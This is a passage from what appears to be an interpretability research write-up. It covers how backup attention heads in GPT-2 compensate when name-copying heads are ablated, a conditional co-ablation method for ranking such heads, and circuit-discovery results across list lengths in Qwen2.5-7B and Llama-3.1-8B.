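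Suppose the main heads add 6 points to the right name's score. Backup heads normally add 1 point, and 4 when the main heads are missing. The best wrong name scores 2 points with 2 people in the list and 5 points with 10. The intact model gives the right name 7 points and answers correctly in both cases. Without the main heads, the right name gets 4 points, enough to win with 2 people but not with 10. A researcher would see no harm at low load and failure at high load, the pattern a standby reserve would produce, even though the main heads supply 6 of the right name's 7 points on both lists in the intact model.

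If the backups were removed as well, the right name would get no points and the model would fail on both lists. The joint ablation would therefore show that the model needs components that give the right name points even for the short list.

GPT-2 has backups that respond in this way. In the main experiment of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the three name-copying heads directly contributed 2.52 points to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and eight known backups contributed 0.57. Removing the three heads raised the backups' contribution to 1.68 and reduced the lead by only 0.28. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

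The paper weakened the three heads at five doses. At each dose, it also removed a backup and measured how much more of the lead the model lost.

| Dose α | Backups' output relative to normal | Further loss from removing a backup | The same for a random head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 0.75 | 1.11 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
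| 1 | 1.15 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backups became more important by about the same amount with each increase in dose, with no sudden jump. Removing a random head changed the lead only slightly, in the model's favour. Normalization is not the main cause of the backups' response. When the researchers held its scaling at the values from the undamaged run, the backups' importance still rose by about 80% as much.

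All the sentences in this test had two people, so the results don't show whether the backups would be enough for a longer list. Backups may also partly explain why ablating ten heads did less harm in the larger models that Gong tested.

### How to find the backups and remove them

A researcher who studies only the undamaged model can easily miss a backup. In a simplified case, let the model's output be

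output = q + (1 − q)b

where *q* is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are gone, and *b* is what the backup supplies. With q = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of *b*, so removing the backup has no effect and it looks the same as a head that does nothing. With q = 0, the output depends entirely on the backup.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore measures the effect of removing each head with and without the main heads present, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are absent. In GPT-2, this ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by their effect in the undamaged model did so 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU, so the method is fast enough to repeat at every load.

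At each load, the researcher would remove the main heads alone, the backups alone, and both together. If the model handles 2 people with either group removed but fails with both removed, the short list requires work that either group can do. In that case the main heads are not a reserve, provided they contribute more than the backups in the undamaged model. If the main heads are idle with 2 people, removing them changes nothing that later heads receive, so the search at that load should find no backups.

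Removing both groups also does more general damage than removing one. As a control, the researcher can remove the main heads together with an equal number of random heads. A gentler test is to freeze the backups by holding their output at its normal level, so they can't respond to the removal. With the main heads gone, freezing the eight known backups in GPT-2 lowered the right name's lead by a further 0.57. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but this figure varied so much between runs that the true effect could easily be zero.

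A search can miss some of the heads that compensate for an ablation. The top eight heads in the GPT-2 ranking included only four of the eight known backups. Heads outside both groups compensated for about half of the loss. Together they went from lowering the right name's lead by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39, about as large a change as the backups' own. If a joint ablation leaves easy prompts unharmed, heads that the researcher hasn't found may still be compensating.

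### Does the model use different parts for short and long lists?

The model may also change its method as the load rises. Suppose it looks up names by position in short lists and by the associated food in long ones. Removing the heads that look up names by food would harm only long lists, so those heads would also look like a reserve. But a reserve adds to the heads already in use at low load, whereas after a complete switch the model would no longer need those earlier heads.

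Rai and colleagues looked for the circuits a model uses on prompts with 2 to 8 pairs of an object and the lettered box that holds it. The model had to name the object in one of the boxes. For each number of pairs, they selected the most important 5% of the connections inside the model, replaced the activity of all the others, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. A score of 1 means all of it remained, and a higher score means the preference is stronger in the circuit than in the whole model.

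| Model | Circuit found with | Score on 2 pairs | Score on 8 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 pairs | 1.11 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 pairs | 1.98 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 pairs | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 pairs | 0.87 | 0.92 |

On long lists, the 2-pair circuit performs much worse than the 8-pair circuit in Qwen. In Llama the difference is only 0.13, barely more than a different sample of test prompts could produce. In both models, the 8-pair circuit works well enough on 2-pair lists. If the models switched completely from one circuit to another as lists grew, each circuit should fail on the other's lists, but this did not happen for any two list lengths from 2 to 8.

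The results fit a circuit that keeps its old connections and gains new ones as the list grows. The new connections could be a reserve, but the test doesn't establish this because it shows which connections are enough for a task, not which ones the model needs.

Qwen's results are also hard to attribute to difficulty. It answered 68% of the 2-pair questions correctly, compared with 98% of the 5-pair questions, so the longer list was easier for this model. Llama answered about 95% of each kind correctly.

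Sentences about people who go to a store and give someone a drink showed the same one-way pattern. In Llama, the three-person circuit scored 0.98 on sentences with either two or three people, but the two-person circuit scored 0.57 on sentences with three. For sums with two or three numbers, the two circuits worked equally well on both kinds of sum.

Counting shared connections is a less reliable test. Circuits for lists of different lengths shared, on average, 61% of their combined connections in Qwen and 66% in Llama. But two circuits found from separate halves of the same set of prompts shared even less, at 58%. The circuits for two and three numbers shared just 36%, yet each could perform the other's task, so overlap can be low even when circuits can do the same things.

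The position of the item being asked about can matter more than the length of the list. With 8 pairs in every prompt, Llama's circuit for the first item scored 0.52 on questions about the last item, while the last item's own circuit scored 0.91. On questions about the first item, the last item's circuit scored 0.79, while the first item's own circuit scored 0.97. A long list has middle positions that a list of 2 lacks, so an experimenter who compares loads should ask about the same position each time, such as the last.

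### Choosing heads at each load

Even if the model doesn't switch heads completely, heads chosen on easy prompts may be only some of those it uses on hard prompts. If the model relies on 10 heads for a list of 2 people and on the same 10 plus 20 more for a list of 10, a search on short lists will find only the first 10. Ablating them may then do less harm on the long list, because the other 20 heads still work. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the part matters less at high load, because the search missed most of it.

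Choosing heads from a mixture of easy and hard prompts can cause the opposite mistake. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit using prompts that were half addition and half questions about boxes. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although circuits found on either task alone were almost useless for the other. Only 28% of its connections appeared in both of the separate circuits. A search over short and long lists together could likewise select heads from two different methods. Ablating all of those heads would then harm the model at every load, just as removing one necessary computation would.

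It is therefore better to choose heads separately at each load and test every set at every load. If the heads chosen with 2 people matter only with 2, and those chosen with 10 matter only with 10, the model has switched methods. If the heads chosen with 2 people are necessary at both loads and the additional heads are necessary only with 10, the additional heads may be a reserve. Intermediate loads are also worth testing because the change may be gradual, as it was for the three ways of looking up a pair that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.
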